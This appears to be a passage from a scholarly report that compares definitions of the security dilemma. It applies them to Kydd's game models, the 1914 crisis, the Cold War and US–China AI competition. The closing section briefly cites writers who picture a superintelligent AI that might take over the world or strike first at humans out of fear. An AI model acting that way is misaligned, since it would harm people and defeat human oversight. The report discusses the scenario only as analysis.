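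A hostile state that defects in the first round earns 2a if it meets a security seeker, and nothing afterwards, for an average of 2at. If it pretends to be a security seeker, it gets a(2t − 1) in the first round, and then has a chance to exploit its partner in the second, which is worth 2t. Defecting at once is at least as good when

2at ≥ a(2t − 1) + 2t, which means a ≥ 2t.

Cooperation is therefore a credible signal when 2t ≤ a ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

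At a trust of 1/3, both types reveal themselves only if the stakes, a, lie between 0.67 and 2. If a is 1, a security seeker expects 0.67 from cooperating and 0.33 from defecting, so it cooperates. A hostile state expects 0.67 from defecting and 0.33 from pretending, so it defects. If a falls to 0.5, a hostile state expects 0.5 from pretending and only 0.33 from defecting, so it pretends. If a rises to 3, a security seeker expects 0.67 from cooperating but 1 from defecting, so it defects.

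A state with a trust of 1/3 would refuse to cooperate in a single round, but it would cooperate early on when there are later rounds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain this as an option value. By cooperating early, the state keeps the chance to cooperate later with a partner that turns out to be friendly, and it can still protect itself later against one that does not.

The signal works because both types lose the same amount when exploited, but only the hostile type gives anything up by not exploiting the other side. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, had already stated the general condition that trustworthy states must be willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. "Costly" is therefore a slightly misleading word for a security seeker's early cooperation, which is a gamble that immediately benefits both sides if the other is friendly too.

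Outside this range, the first round reveals less. When trust is low and the stakes are too small, hostile states sometimes cooperate to set up a later betrayal, so security seekers can only partly trust the cooperation they see. When the stakes are too large, everyone defects in both rounds. When trust is above one half and the first round is minor, both types cooperate in it, so a security seeker learns nothing before the more important second round.

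### How little room low trust leaves

Kydd concludes that security seekers can find signals to reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The formula supports this because 1 − 2t is less than 1 whenever t is above zero, so the upper limit is higher than the lower one. But the gap between the limits closes quickly as t approaches zero.

| Trust | Lowest stakes | Highest stakes | Highest ÷ lowest |
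|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0204 | 1.02 |

When trust is 0.1, a government that aimed for the middle of the range would miss the range if it misjudged the stakes by more than about 11 per cent. At 0.01, the margin for error is about 1 per cent. No government can measure the importance of a troop withdrawal that precisely, and its rival may value the withdrawal differently. Kydd is right that a suitable signal always exists in the model, but knowing this may not help bitter rivals much in finding it.

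### Rational spirals and what a conflict reveals

Jervis's spiral model relied partly on psychology. In his 1997 article *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd showed that one state's military build-up can give another good reason to be more afraid, even if nobody is biased.

Suppose a state has a trust of 0.6 in its neighbour, and the neighbour then enlarges its army. If hostile states do this 90 per cent of the time and security seekers 50 per cent of the time, trust should fall to about 0.45. That is below one half, so the state arms, which gives the neighbour the same reason to become more suspicious. If both are security seekers, they have ended up in an arms race even though each made a correct inference from the evidence. The state would have learned nothing from the build-up if security seekers enlarged their armies as often as hostile states do.

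MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on spirals also describe a security dilemma without misperception. In the notes, a state arms because it sees no other way to be safe, even though it knows that its arms threaten others and expects a hostile response. In Kydd's version, by contrast, a security seeker that arms against another security seeker is mistaken about its rival, although it weighed the evidence properly.

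Kydd calls a spiral tragic when both sides are security seekers, and he argues that most spirals are not. For example, if each state in 100 pairs has a 70 per cent chance of being a security seeker, then on average 49 pairs consist of two security seekers and 51 include at least one hostile state. Each government gets an intelligence report on the other that is right 90 per cent of the time, and a security seeker arms if the report is bad. In about 9 of the 49 friendly pairs, at least one side gets a bad report and arms. Hostile states always arm, so at least one side arms in all 51 other pairs. Only about 9 of the 60 resulting conflicts, or 15 per cent, are therefore tragic. If the reports were right 99 per cent of the time, the share would drop to about 2 per cent.

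On the same numbers, an observer who sees a conflict should trust the states involved less, because the chance that both are security seekers falls from 49 per cent before any conflict to 15 per cent once they are in one. Tang warns that a spiral does not prove a security dilemma, and in this case the spiral is even evidence against one in the strict sense.

If security seekers were far more common than this, say 95 per cent of states, and everybody knew it, a bad report would still leave a 68 per cent chance that the neighbour was friendly. A security seeker would ignore the report and cooperate, so most of the tragic conflicts would never start. This argument requires trust to match reality, however. If security seekers are common but governments believe they are rare, many conflicts could be tragic, and a history of bad relations could easily leave governments with that belief.

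Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept Kydd's result for a single encounter but find that it can fail when two groups deal with each other repeatedly. In their model, the groups take turns moving first, and the second group has a small chance of mistaking a peaceful move for a hostile one. If both groups can see that this has happened, the misunderstanding eventually clears up, because the first group keeps cooperating until the second sees its move correctly. If each group knows only what it saw itself, one early mistake can trap them in permanent conflict, because the first group meets hostility after a peaceful move and, not knowing that the move was misread, concludes that the other group is probably hostile.

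In a further variant, each generation remembers only the other side's most recent move, and conflict comes in cycles. A mistake starts a conflict that lasts for some time. Eventually a generation reasons that, after so many rounds, a mistake was quite likely, so the conflict is weak evidence of what the other side is like. That generation then tries cooperating again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties alternated between civil war and peace from the 1850s to the 1950s.

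Better information helps surprisingly little in this variant. With the stag hunt payoffs and a starting trust of 0.8, if 5 per cent of peaceful moves look hostile, peace restarts every third round and two friendly groups spend about 10 per cent of rounds in conflict. If only 1 per cent look hostile, each apparently hostile move damages trust more, because an innocent explanation is less likely. Peace then restarts only every fourteenth round, and conflict falls by only about a quarter, to about 7 per cent of rounds.

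Kydd could correctly reply that tragic conflicts are still a minority in this example, since pairs that include a hostile group are always in conflict. His advice to observers therefore mostly holds. But he also expected tragic spirals to become rarer as information improved, and in this example they persist almost regardless of how good the information is.

### A dilemma of degree and belief

For Tang, two states either are in a security dilemma or are not, depending on facts about them. In Kydd's model, two security seekers can face a more or less severe dilemma, depending on their trust and the payoffs. With a trust of 0.9, they cooperate without difficulty. At 0.45, they would arm if they had only one round, but a wide range of early gestures could reassure them. At 0.1, they need a gesture of almost exactly the right size.

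The dilemma also depends on belief, because news about a rival can start or end a conflict without changing what either side wants. If each state knew the other's type for certain, there would be no dilemma. Booth and Wheeler also locate the dilemma in the observer's uncertainty, but Kydd's model includes the states' true types as well as their beliefs. It can therefore describe the hard choice a government faces and distinguish tragic conflicts from other conflicts.

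Kydd's security seeker differs from Tang's defensive realist state because Kydd classifies states by the outcome they prefer, while Tang classifies them by whether they are prepared to threaten others deliberately. The government that seized the mountain pass out of fear is malign for Tang, but in Kydd's model it may be a security seeker that lacked enough trust. This makes the model useful for studying fear-driven aggression, which Tang's definition excludes, but the model has no separate category for Glaser's states that are both greedy and afraid. Because it has only two types, reassurance either works completely or does not change what a state does in the end.

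### Signals that are too risky or too cheap

Offensive realists doubt that states can use the kind of signals Kydd describes. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) attributes this objection to Evan Braden Montgomery and Sebastian Rosato and calls it a "Goldilocks problem". When a state is insecure, a concession large enough to reassure its rival is too dangerous to make. When the state is safe enough to make the concession, a hostile state in the same position could safely make it too, and would do so to hide its intentions while it waited for a better opportunity.

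Montgomery applies this to weapons in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*. If defence has the advantage, even greedy states will buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals nothing about a state's motives. A state would then have to make a large concession to distinguish itself from greedy ones. He argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. One of his cases is Nikita Khrushchev, who cut the Soviet army by well over a million men in the later 1950s. Khrushchev was also coming to rely on nuclear missiles, so Western officials could attribute the cuts to modernisation.

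The two halves of this objection correspond to the two limits in Kydd's formula. A signal is too weak to be convincing if the stakes are below 2t and too risky if they are above 2t/(1 − 2t). Kydd answers that there is always some range between these limits. This convincingly rebuts the claim that useful signals cannot exist, and Yoder and Haynes even call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states. A rational government cannot simply assume the worst when it has evidence to the contrary. But Montgomery and Rosato can still make the weaker claim that governments rarely find signals within this range, and the table suggests that this is plausible when trust is very low. Rosato's finding that the security dilemma almost invariably makes great powers compete would then describe what usually happens, even if a better outcome was possible.

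Reviewers of Kydd's book found limits in its models that affect this dispute. The players can only cooperate or defect, so they cannot adjust an action to make it more informative. Kydd's conclusion depends on states finding a signal of the right size, but in the two-round game they cannot choose the stakes.

Learning also plays a smaller role in Kydd's other models than the talk of spirals suggests. Either the game ends before the players can use what they have learned, or they learn from outside reports, as in the example of the 100 pairs, rather than from the rival's choices. Such models cannot show how a state might bluff or test a rival with a small provocation. Because the models allow many patterns of behaviour, depending on the players' beliefs, a historical case that fits is only weak evidence for them.

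### Yoder and Haynes's experiment

Brandon Yoder and Kyle Haynes tested the reassurance game in a laboratory at Purdue University. Their 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, each played 24 to 43 games, producing 8,046 observations. In each game, a computer paired the players at random and assigned each to be a security seeker or a hostile type. In the second round, a security seeker earned $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for exploiting the other player, $0.33 for mutual defection and nothing if exploited. A hostile player earned $0.67 for mutual cooperation and $1 for exploiting the other player, with the other amounts unchanged. These are the stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma payoffs, respectively, on a different scale.

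Each player knew their own type and the chance (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3) that the other was a security seeker. The first-round stakes took six values between 0.2 and 2. After the first round, each player guessed the other's type, stated how confident they were, and earned $0.50 for a correct guess.

The signals had effects in the direction Kydd predicted. As the stakes rose, both types cooperated less in the first round, but hostile players stopped cooperating at lower stakes than security seekers did. Security seekers made up fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated at stakes of 0.2 and nearly 85 per cent at stakes of 2. Players noticed this, and a partner's cooperation raised their trust more when the stakes were higher. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

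However, security seekers cooperated with each other far less often than the model predicts. It predicts that all of them would do so in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all levels of trust combined, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 per cent, at stakes of 0.6. At the highest level of trust, it peaked at 54 per cent. At the lowest, pairs of security seekers cooperated only 20 to 40 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes (between 0.4 and 1).

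Excessive caution explains much of this. Yoder and Haynes calculated when a security seeker would have gained by cooperating in the first round, given how the other players actually behaved. In those cases, 43.4 per cent defected anyway. At high trust and stakes of 0.6, defecting earned an average of $0.65, against $0.91 for cooperating. Where cooperating first was the better choice, players who defected raised their trust less after seeing a partner cooperate than players who cooperated did. They also guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

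A few cautious players can also make caution sensible for others. Suppose trust is 1/3 but only 60 per cent of security seekers cooperate. The chance of meeting a cooperative partner is then 0.2, and the highest stakes at which cooperation is worthwhile fall from 2 to roughly 0.67. In preliminary trials at this level of trust, reassurance did work best at lower stakes than the model predicts.

Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what anarchy forces rational states to do but may describe how some people behave. That seems right, because the players all faced the same incentives and only some assumed the worst. This result suggests looking for the causes of worst-case thinking in particular leaders and governments rather than in the international system.

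It is unclear whether governments would do better than the students. Officials have more experience and can talk to each other, which the players could not. But the players knew the exact odds that their partner was friendly, agreed on the stakes and saw each other's moves without error, advantages no foreign ministry has. The lowest level of trust tested was 1/3, where the workable range is still wide. Reassurance would presumably be harder between rivals who trust each other much less than that, but the experiment does not show how much harder.

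### Reassurance through domestic policy

Researchers have since looked for situations in which reassurance is easier or harder than in Kydd's original game. Yoder, Haynes and others extended the model to rivals whose relative power is changing and found that credible signals remain possible in theory. Political scientists have also recently asked whether a government can reassure a rival through its actions at home.

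Domestic policy is attractive because its benefits depend much less on the rival's reply. A state that cuts its army is in danger if its neighbour does not do the same, but most of the benefits and drawbacks of freeing political prisoners or letting people start businesses are the same whatever the neighbour does. If the rival cannot exploit the policy, the risk of exploitation no longer limits the stakes, so the government can make a very large gesture without having to judge its size carefully. The leading example is Gorbachev's domestic reforms, which began before his main arms agreements.

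However, a domestic policy can build trust only if it is evidence of a government's foreign intentions, and it is usually weak evidence. Suppose trust is 0.1, and security-seeking governments would free their dissidents half the time and hostile ones a tenth of the time. Seeing the dissidents freed should raise trust to about 0.36, which is still below one half and so too low to justify full cooperation. But if trust rose this much on both sides, the range of stakes at which a later military gesture could work would widen from 0.2–0.25 to 0.71–2.5. A domestic reform can therefore make arms control possible even if it does not create enough trust for full cooperation by itself.

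Illiberal policies can also reassure another state. After Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in a military coup in May 1961, American intelligence could not rule out that he was a communist agent, because he had once had communist ties. The United States at first withheld its support. Park's government suppressed communists at home and pushed through economic reforms that it wanted anyway, and by the end of the year President Kennedy had received him at the White House. The crackdown reassured Washington because it suggested that Park would side with the United States abroad, and it would have worried a communist government for the same reason.

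## The July 1914 crisis and the Cold War under the three definitions

Historians have far more evidence about the First World War and the Cold War than anyone is likely to have about a current rivalry, so if the definitions can settle any cases, they should settle these. But Jervis was not hopeful. He wrote in 2001 that if scholars could not decide whether the First World War came from a security dilemma, disagreement about the Cold War would hardly be surprising.

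### What Germany wanted in July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised to support Austria against Serbia even if Russia intervened, and Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation two days later. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and Britain entered the war on 4 August after German troops invaded Belgium.

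The argument for calling the July crisis a security dilemma starts with the belief, held by many European generals, that attacking early gave a great advantage. Van Evera (1984) quotes the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, saying that "the offensive is the best defense", and argues that such assumptions guided the Schlieffen Plan for rapid attacks on Belgium, France and Russia. Germany hoped to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready, so each day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not made Germany less safe. Russia knew its army was slow, so it also had reason to start early. Each country could call its mobilisation a precaution, but mobilising endangered the other.

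In Kydd's model, this belief could change a government's decision. With the stag hunt payoffs, raising the loss from being caught unprepared from 1 to 4 raises the trust a state needs to wait from 0.5 to 0.8, so a government that was 70 per cent sure of its neighbour would mobilise instead. Defence soon proved much stronger on the western front than the generals had thought, so the danger of waiting was partly a misperception.

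Whether Germany and Russia were in a security dilemma in Tang's sense depends on what German leaders intended, and historians disagree. Some think that Berlin miscalculated, hoping that Russia would stay out while Austria punished Serbia, and became alarmed when this looked unlikely. On the night of 29 July the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, urged Vienna to accept mediation. If this view is right, Germany and Russia may have been in a dilemma until the last days of July. Even on this view, Germany had encouraged an attack on Serbia, which is hard to reconcile with not intentionally threatening other states.

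Other historians think that Germany wanted to fight Russia before Russia grew too strong. Russia had begun expanding its army and was due to finish in 1917. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled Moltke telling him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight a preventive war while it could still win. If these historians are right, Germany acted out of fear but intended to attack, so Tang would say that any dilemma ended when Germany chose war. In Kydd's model, Germany could still be a security seeker with too little trust, and the war could be tragic if Russia was a security seeker too.

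The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany was making a bid for world power. His evidence included a list of war aims from September 1914, which proposed taking French iron ore and turning Belgium into a vassal state. If Germany already had these aims in July, it was malign by Tang's definition and hostile in Kydd's model. The list is weaker evidence of Germany's aims in July than it looks, because governments often become more ambitious once a war has begun. Fear and ambition are also hard to separate, because many Germans believed, as Jervis notes, that their country faced a choice of "world power or decline", and someone who believes that will regard expansion as a way to survive.

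Booth and Wheeler's definition instead requires evidence of what each cabinet believed at each stage. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, spent much of July hoping that Germany would restrain Austria. On 29 July Bethmann Hollweg asked Britain to stay neutral and promised to take no French territory in Europe, but he would not promise the same for French colonies. After that, Grey had much less reason to wonder what Germany was planning. Moltke may have stopped wondering about Russia's intentions before the assassination. If so, Britain faced a dilemma of interpretation for most of July, while the German general staff saw only a strategic challenge.

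Any judgment about 1914 also has to specify a pair of states. Austria attacked Serbia on purpose, so Tang's definition excludes that pair whatever Germany wanted. The alliances then connected this war to several other relationships, the kind of complication Tang warns about when a third party becomes involved.

### Why neither threats nor concessions would have been enough

Jack Snyder introduced the imperialist's security dilemma in a 1985 essay on the war. He argued that neither threats alone nor concessions alone could have handled Germany, because it was both ambitious and insecure. Threats would have added to its fear of encirclement, and concessions would have encouraged it to expect more.

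Two earlier crises suggest why. In March 1909 Russia gave in to a German demand that it accept Austria's annexation of Bosnia, so German leaders had some reason in 1914 to hope it would give in again. In 1911 Britain publicly supported France against Germany over Morocco, and Germany enlarged its army in 1912 and again in 1913. These events had other causes too, but they fit Snyder's account better than one in which Germany was only greedy or only afraid.

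The best policy towards such a state would have been to make an attack look hopeless while giving Germany little to fear if it remained at peace. For example, France and Russia could have invested more in border defences and less in planning a rapid Russian advance into East Prussia. That would have been difficult, because France wanted the Russian advance to draw German troops away from the French border.

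Snyder's argument holds only if Germany's fear and ambition both mattered. If Germany was only frightened, reassurance might have been enough, and if Fischer was right about its ambitions, what was mainly needed was deterrence.

### Jervis's answer on the Cold War

In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis began by describing the evidence the archives should contain if it was one. Both sides would have regretted the conflict and been open to ways of reducing it, but worried that being reasonable would look weak. Neither would have taken opportunities to expand unless it thought its own security required this. The main obstacle to settling disputes would have been the fear of exploitation, rather than the disputes themselves.

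Stalin does badly on this test. He sought gains in northern Iran and Turkey, and he approved North Korea's attack on South Korea in 1950. Jervis thinks oil and border security might explain his aims in Iran and Turkey, but that Korea is harder to explain this way. Stalin did hold back in Greece, but he usually showed restraint where he expected strong Western resistance. He also needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home, so friendlier relations with the West would have threatened his rule. Jervis doubts that anything short of an American withdrawal from Western Europe and Soviet influence over much of the continent could have made him feel secure.

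The United States comes closer to passing the test. Jervis believes that American leaders would gladly have kept the status quo but did not think it would last. An official statement of American aims in 1948 called for reducing Soviet power and influence, and the government pursued this through covert action and psychological warfare. Jervis says it was "fear that motivated the United States to seek gains". He sees a deep security dilemma here because the effect on the Soviet Union was much the same as if the motive had been ambition.

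Stalin's successors were more hopeful about peace, but they still expected communism to spread and thought they had a duty to help it. When Nikita Khrushchev met John F. Kennedy in Vienna in 1961, he denied that the Soviet Union imposed its system on others and said only that communism would triumph. Kennedy replied that minorities allied with Moscow were seizing power in countries associated with the United States. Better information about each other's motives would not have ended this disagreement, because Khrushchev thought that preserving the status quo meant trying to stop history, while Kennedy thought that changing it endangered American security.

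Jervis found stronger elements of a security dilemma in the arms competition. He argues that from the mid-1960s, leaders on both sides built nuclear weapons mainly because they feared falling behind. In Europe, the archives had revealed no serious Soviet plan for an unprovoked attack on the West. But Soviet forces were organised to take the offensive, so Western governments had to assume the worst. The United States responded by developing larger and more varied nuclear forces, which threatened the Soviet Union. A more defensive Soviet posture could have made both sides safer.

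He still concluded that the Cold War was mostly not a security dilemma. It had elements of one, but its root was a clash of social systems, and he saw little reason to think that even the best diplomacy could have ended it. Fear had given generals a reason to hurry in July 1914, but he pointed out that fear of nuclear war often made leaders more careful. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Khrushchev did not press for everything he might have obtained.

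### Tang and Kydd on the same conflict

Tang agrees with Jervis that there was no security dilemma under Stalin, but he thinks there was a deep one after Stalin died in 1953. His view requires the later Soviet leaders to have been benign, at least in their dealings with the United States, but Jervis says they were unwilling to give up opportunities to expand.

Tang's view of the later period is hard to reconcile with his definition. The Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia were deliberate, and from 1958 Khrushchev threatened the Western position in Berlin. Tang could answer that what matters is how the two superpowers treated each other, and that neither planned to attack the other. This answer works better for Hungary than for Berlin, where American troops were stationed. Khrushchev's threats make it difficult to show that he was trying to protect East Germany without deliberately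 threatening American security.

In their H-Diplo essay, Booth and Wheeler describe the later period another way, suggesting that the superpowers could be security seekers on some matters, notably nuclear weapons, while each tried to undermine the other in a global ideological contest. This fits Jervis's evidence well. It is harder to reconcile with Tang's definition, which classifies a whole state as benign or malign, and with Kydd's model, which gives each state a single type.

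In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd compared two accounts of how the Cold War began. In the revisionist account, it was a spiral between two security seekers, which would make it tragic in his sense. Kydd concluded that the traditional account was closer to the truth, and that a security-minded United States, fairly trusting at first, faced a suspicious and possibly expansionist Soviet Union.

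If Soviet conduct in Iran, Turkey and Eastern Europe was more typical of a hostile state than of a security seeker, American leaders had good reason to lose trust and arm, even if Stalin secretly wanted only safety. But Kydd's claim that the conflict was not tragic also requires that Stalin was in fact hostile, and for that he relies on much the same evidence as Tang and Jervis.

### Gorbachev's concessions as signals

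Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. According to *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016), he believed that the superpowers were in a spiral of fear and mistrust.

The first major arms agreement of Gorbachev's time in office was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987. It banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev had made most of the concessions. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles depend on limits to Reagan's planned missile defence system. He later accepted inspections of Soviet missile sites and agreed to include missiles in Asia as well as Europe. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that proposals for even deeper cuts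 and more intrusive inspections also came mostly from the Soviet side.

Kydd uses his theory of costly signals to explain how Gorbachev reassured the West. In the reassurance game, a concession builds trust only if a hostile state would be less willing to make it. By that standard, the INF Treaty was useful but fairly weak evidence. The Soviet Union could still hit any target in Western Europe with its long-range missiles, and the treaty removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. A hostile Soviet leader might have accepted the treaty, although he would probably have disliked the inspections.

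The Soviet Union gave up more by withdrawing from Afghanistan, which it finished doing in February 1989. Its troops had fought there for nine years, more than 14,000 of them had died, and they left a communist government to fight without them. A state that wanted to spread communism by force would have found this harder than trading away missiles. But Soviet troops were not winning, and even an ambitious government may leave a losing war. The United States had withdrawn from Vietnam without abandoning its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

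How much a state sacrifices to send a signal matters less than the difference in how each type of state would behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose American trust in the Soviet Union starts at 0.2.

| Soviet action | Chance a security seeker would do it | Chance a hostile state would do it | American trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the INF Treaty | 90% | 50% | 0.31 |
| Leaves Afghanistan | 80% | 30% | 0.55 |
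| Lets Eastern Europe go | 80% | 5% | 0.95 |

The last row refers to 1989, when Gorbachev allowed the communist governments of Eastern Europe to fall. The region was both a buffer and a base for Soviet forces, so a hostile state would have had strong reasons to keep it. In Kydd's account, the dramatic and often unilateral Soviet steps to disengage from Europe eventually persuaded even the most suspicious observers.

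### Gorbachev's trust in Reagan

Kydd explains how Americans came to trust Gorbachev. Wheeler and colleagues ask how Gorbachev came to trust Reagan enough to make the concessions. With security dilemma sensibility, he could see that the West was afraid, but acting on this was still risky. They argue that his meetings with Reagan in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986 convinced him that Reagan would not exploit Soviet concessions. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, also thinks there would have been no treaty if the two leaders had not come to trust each other.

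On this reading, Reagan's favourite proverb, "trust, but verify", is incomplete. Inspections can substitute for trust, but admitting foreign inspectors makes a government vulnerable, so it may need some trust before it agrees to them. The Reagan administration mostly did not match Gorbachev's concessions, but it did not exploit them or boast about them, and Wheeler and colleagues think this was enough to reinforce his confidence.

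Critics object that Soviet nuclear weapons gave Gorbachev a wide margin of safety, so his concessions risked little. Wheeler and colleagues answer that vulnerability depends on how those involved perceive it. The chief of the Soviet general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, thought an earlier decision to allow inspections was so dangerous that he accused the Soviet negotiator of treason. This is a good reply on whether the concessions took courage, but a less convincing answer to Kydd's question, because Americans judging the treaty needed to know what a hostile Soviet leader would have lost by signing it.

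The evidence for personal trust is also mixed. In April 1987 Gorbachev complained to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that the administration's position was "extortion", but he then made further concessions. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev listed several motives, including Gorbachev's belief that nobody would attack the Soviet Union. If Gorbachev believed this, he would have needed less trust in Reagan to give up some missiles. Economic weakness also pushed him towards arms control, although Wheeler and colleagues argue that his main rivals for the leadership in 1985 would probably have been more confrontational under the same pressure.

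Gorbachev's success does not show that similar gestures would have worked in 1947. Kydd's model holds each state's preferences fixed during the game and does not explain why they change. Jervis thinks Soviet preferences did change, and that the Cold War could end only after Gorbachev stopped seeing international politics as a class struggle. If he is right, the West was learning about a new kind of Soviet government and may have been right about the old one.

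### The verdicts

The entries for Tang on the years before 1985, Kydd on the beginning and end of the Cold War, and Booth and Wheeler on Gorbachev give those scholars' own conclusions. The other entries are this report's application of their definitions to the evidence above.

| Case | Tang | Booth and Wheeler | Kydd |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1914, if Germany miscalculated** | Possible dilemma with Russia until late July | Dilemma for any government still unsure | Tragic if Russia was also a security seeker |
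| **1914, if Germany chose preventive war from fear** | Any dilemma ended with that choice | Dilemma for Britain, strategic challenge for Germany | Tragic if Russia was also a security seeker |
| **1914, if Germany wanted to expand** | No dilemma | Dilemma for any government still unsure | Not tragic |
| **Cold War under Stalin** | Spiral without a dilemma | Dilemma until Western leaders judged him a definite threat | Probably not tragic |
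| **Cold War, 1953–85** | Deep dilemma | Dilemma whenever leaders were unsure | Depends on whether Soviet leaders were security seekers |
| **Cold War under Gorbachev** | Dilemma, if both sides were benign | Dilemma eased by sensibility and trust | Successful reassurance |

### Disagreements about facts and about words

If a complete record of what every leader intended would settle a dispute between two scholars, they disagree about facts rather than words. Such a record would leave Fischer and the historians who think Germany miscalculated with little to argue about, because they disagree about what happened in Berlin. It would also settle much of the dispute between Tang and Jervis over the years after 1953, which depends on whether Soviet leaders were still prepared to threaten the United States to make gains.

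The same record would not settle the argument between Tang and Snyder over 1914. If it showed that Germany was both greedy and afraid, Snyder would still call the situation an imperialist's security dilemma, and Tang would still say that there is no security dilemma when one side is aggressive. Booth and Wheeler could agree with Tang that Germany was malign and still say that Britain faced a dilemma, because Grey did not have the record in July 1914.

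The archives are incomplete, and scholars sometimes use them to answer the wrong question. Jervis points out that Soviet documents cannot refute revisionist claims about American motives, because Stalin's intentions, benign or malign, are not evidence of what American leaders wanted. He adds that even complete records might not show how Soviet leaders would have responded to an untried American peace initiative. The claim that the Cold War was avoidable is also a claim about what would have happened if leaders had acted differently.

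Some cases stay ambiguous even when the facts are fairly clear, because leaders pursue one goal for the sake of another. Jervis gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. If Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba to protect the island and the Soviet Union, his motive was defensive. Later research suggested that he also wanted to put pressure on the West over Berlin, which is an offensive motive. But he probably wanted that pressure to support East Germany and keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, which are defensive goals. Tang can avoid part of this problem by asking only whether Khrushchev meant to threaten the United States, and it is hard to argue that he did not in October 1962.

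## Whether AI competition meets Tang's criteria

Many writers on AI warn of a security dilemma between the United States and China, but they seldom define it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think "an intense security dilemma and arms race" could result from the belief that whoever first builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could take over the world. They define neither "security dilemma" nor "arms race". Later they apply "security dilemma" to humans and a superintelligent AI, which might each strike first out of fear even if both would prefer to cooperate. This use is closer to Tang's, since neither side would want the conflict and both would lack a higher authority.

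Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, do define a security dilemma, as a situation in which one state's defensive measures look like threats to another and the resulting escalation leaves both less secure. This textbook definition treats the spiral as part of the dilemma and leaves open what else the two states might want. They argue that talk of an AI race "manufactures" a security dilemma because each country's investment looks aggressive to the other. Tang would probably object to "manufactures", as he did to Kaufman's verb, because talk cannot create anarchy, though it could activate a dormant dilemma or make an active one worse.

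*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, uses the term "security dilemma" only in passing, and its editors set no common definitions. One contributor, Karl Mueller, observes that a country which threatens to punish attacks on its AI facilities needs forces that can attack, and that this could generate a security dilemma. The editors ask whether arms control could solve security dilemmas that "might emerge". On Tang's account, if the two countries are both benign and armed, they are already in at least a dormant dilemma.

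Two earlier works are more explicit. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) adopts Jervis's 1978 definition, which requires only that one state's search for security reduce the security of others. This definition covers nearly any weapon a rival has reason to dislike. Brown's *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics* asks whether four of Tang's eight aspects were present in the competition between the United States and China up to 2019. Brown judged that both states sought security and that both were building up AI out of uncertainty about the other. But Brown also required a chain of at least three moves, each provoked by the one before, and concluded that there was no security dilemma because the chain had broken. American reports on AI in 2016 seemed to prompt China's national AI plan of July 2017, but the Trump administration made no major reply until February 2019.

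Tang's three essential conditions (anarchy, no malign intentions on either side, and some accumulation of power) lead to the opposite conclusion from the same findings, because they do not require a cycle of reactions. Brown's finding that both states sought security matters more under these conditions, but the evidence for it was thin. It consisted largely of trade talks, past agreements and friendly public remarks, such as Trump's 2019 prediction that the two countries would be "strategic partners".

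### Anarchy between states and between companies

Anarchy is the easiest condition to check. Nobody can protect the United States and China from each other, or make either keep a promise about AI. Scharre illustrates this with financial markets, where programs that trade in milliseconds have caused sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast, and the trading firms had to accept them. If the automated systems of two armies escalated a fight in the same way, no regulator could halt both. The governments would have to agree on a halt themselves and trust each other to observe it.

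OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete under an American government that can enforce rules on all of them. If one stole another's software, the victim could sue, and none of them needs an army in case the others attack. The government can also restrain them directly, a power no one has over Washington or Beijing. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War*.

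The companies also differ from states in that they compete for customers, investors and profit, and one can go out of business without endangering a country's survival. Some of their leaders may sincerely fear what a less careful rival would build, much as states fear each other. But a government could relieve that fear by imposing the same safety rules on every company, while states have no government above them to do the same.

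One objection is that the largest AI companies are outgrowing their governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion in federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, and suggests that technology companies are becoming comparable in power to countries in some respects. But money is a poor measure of sovereignty, and a government that chooses not to regulate companies still has the authority to regulate them.

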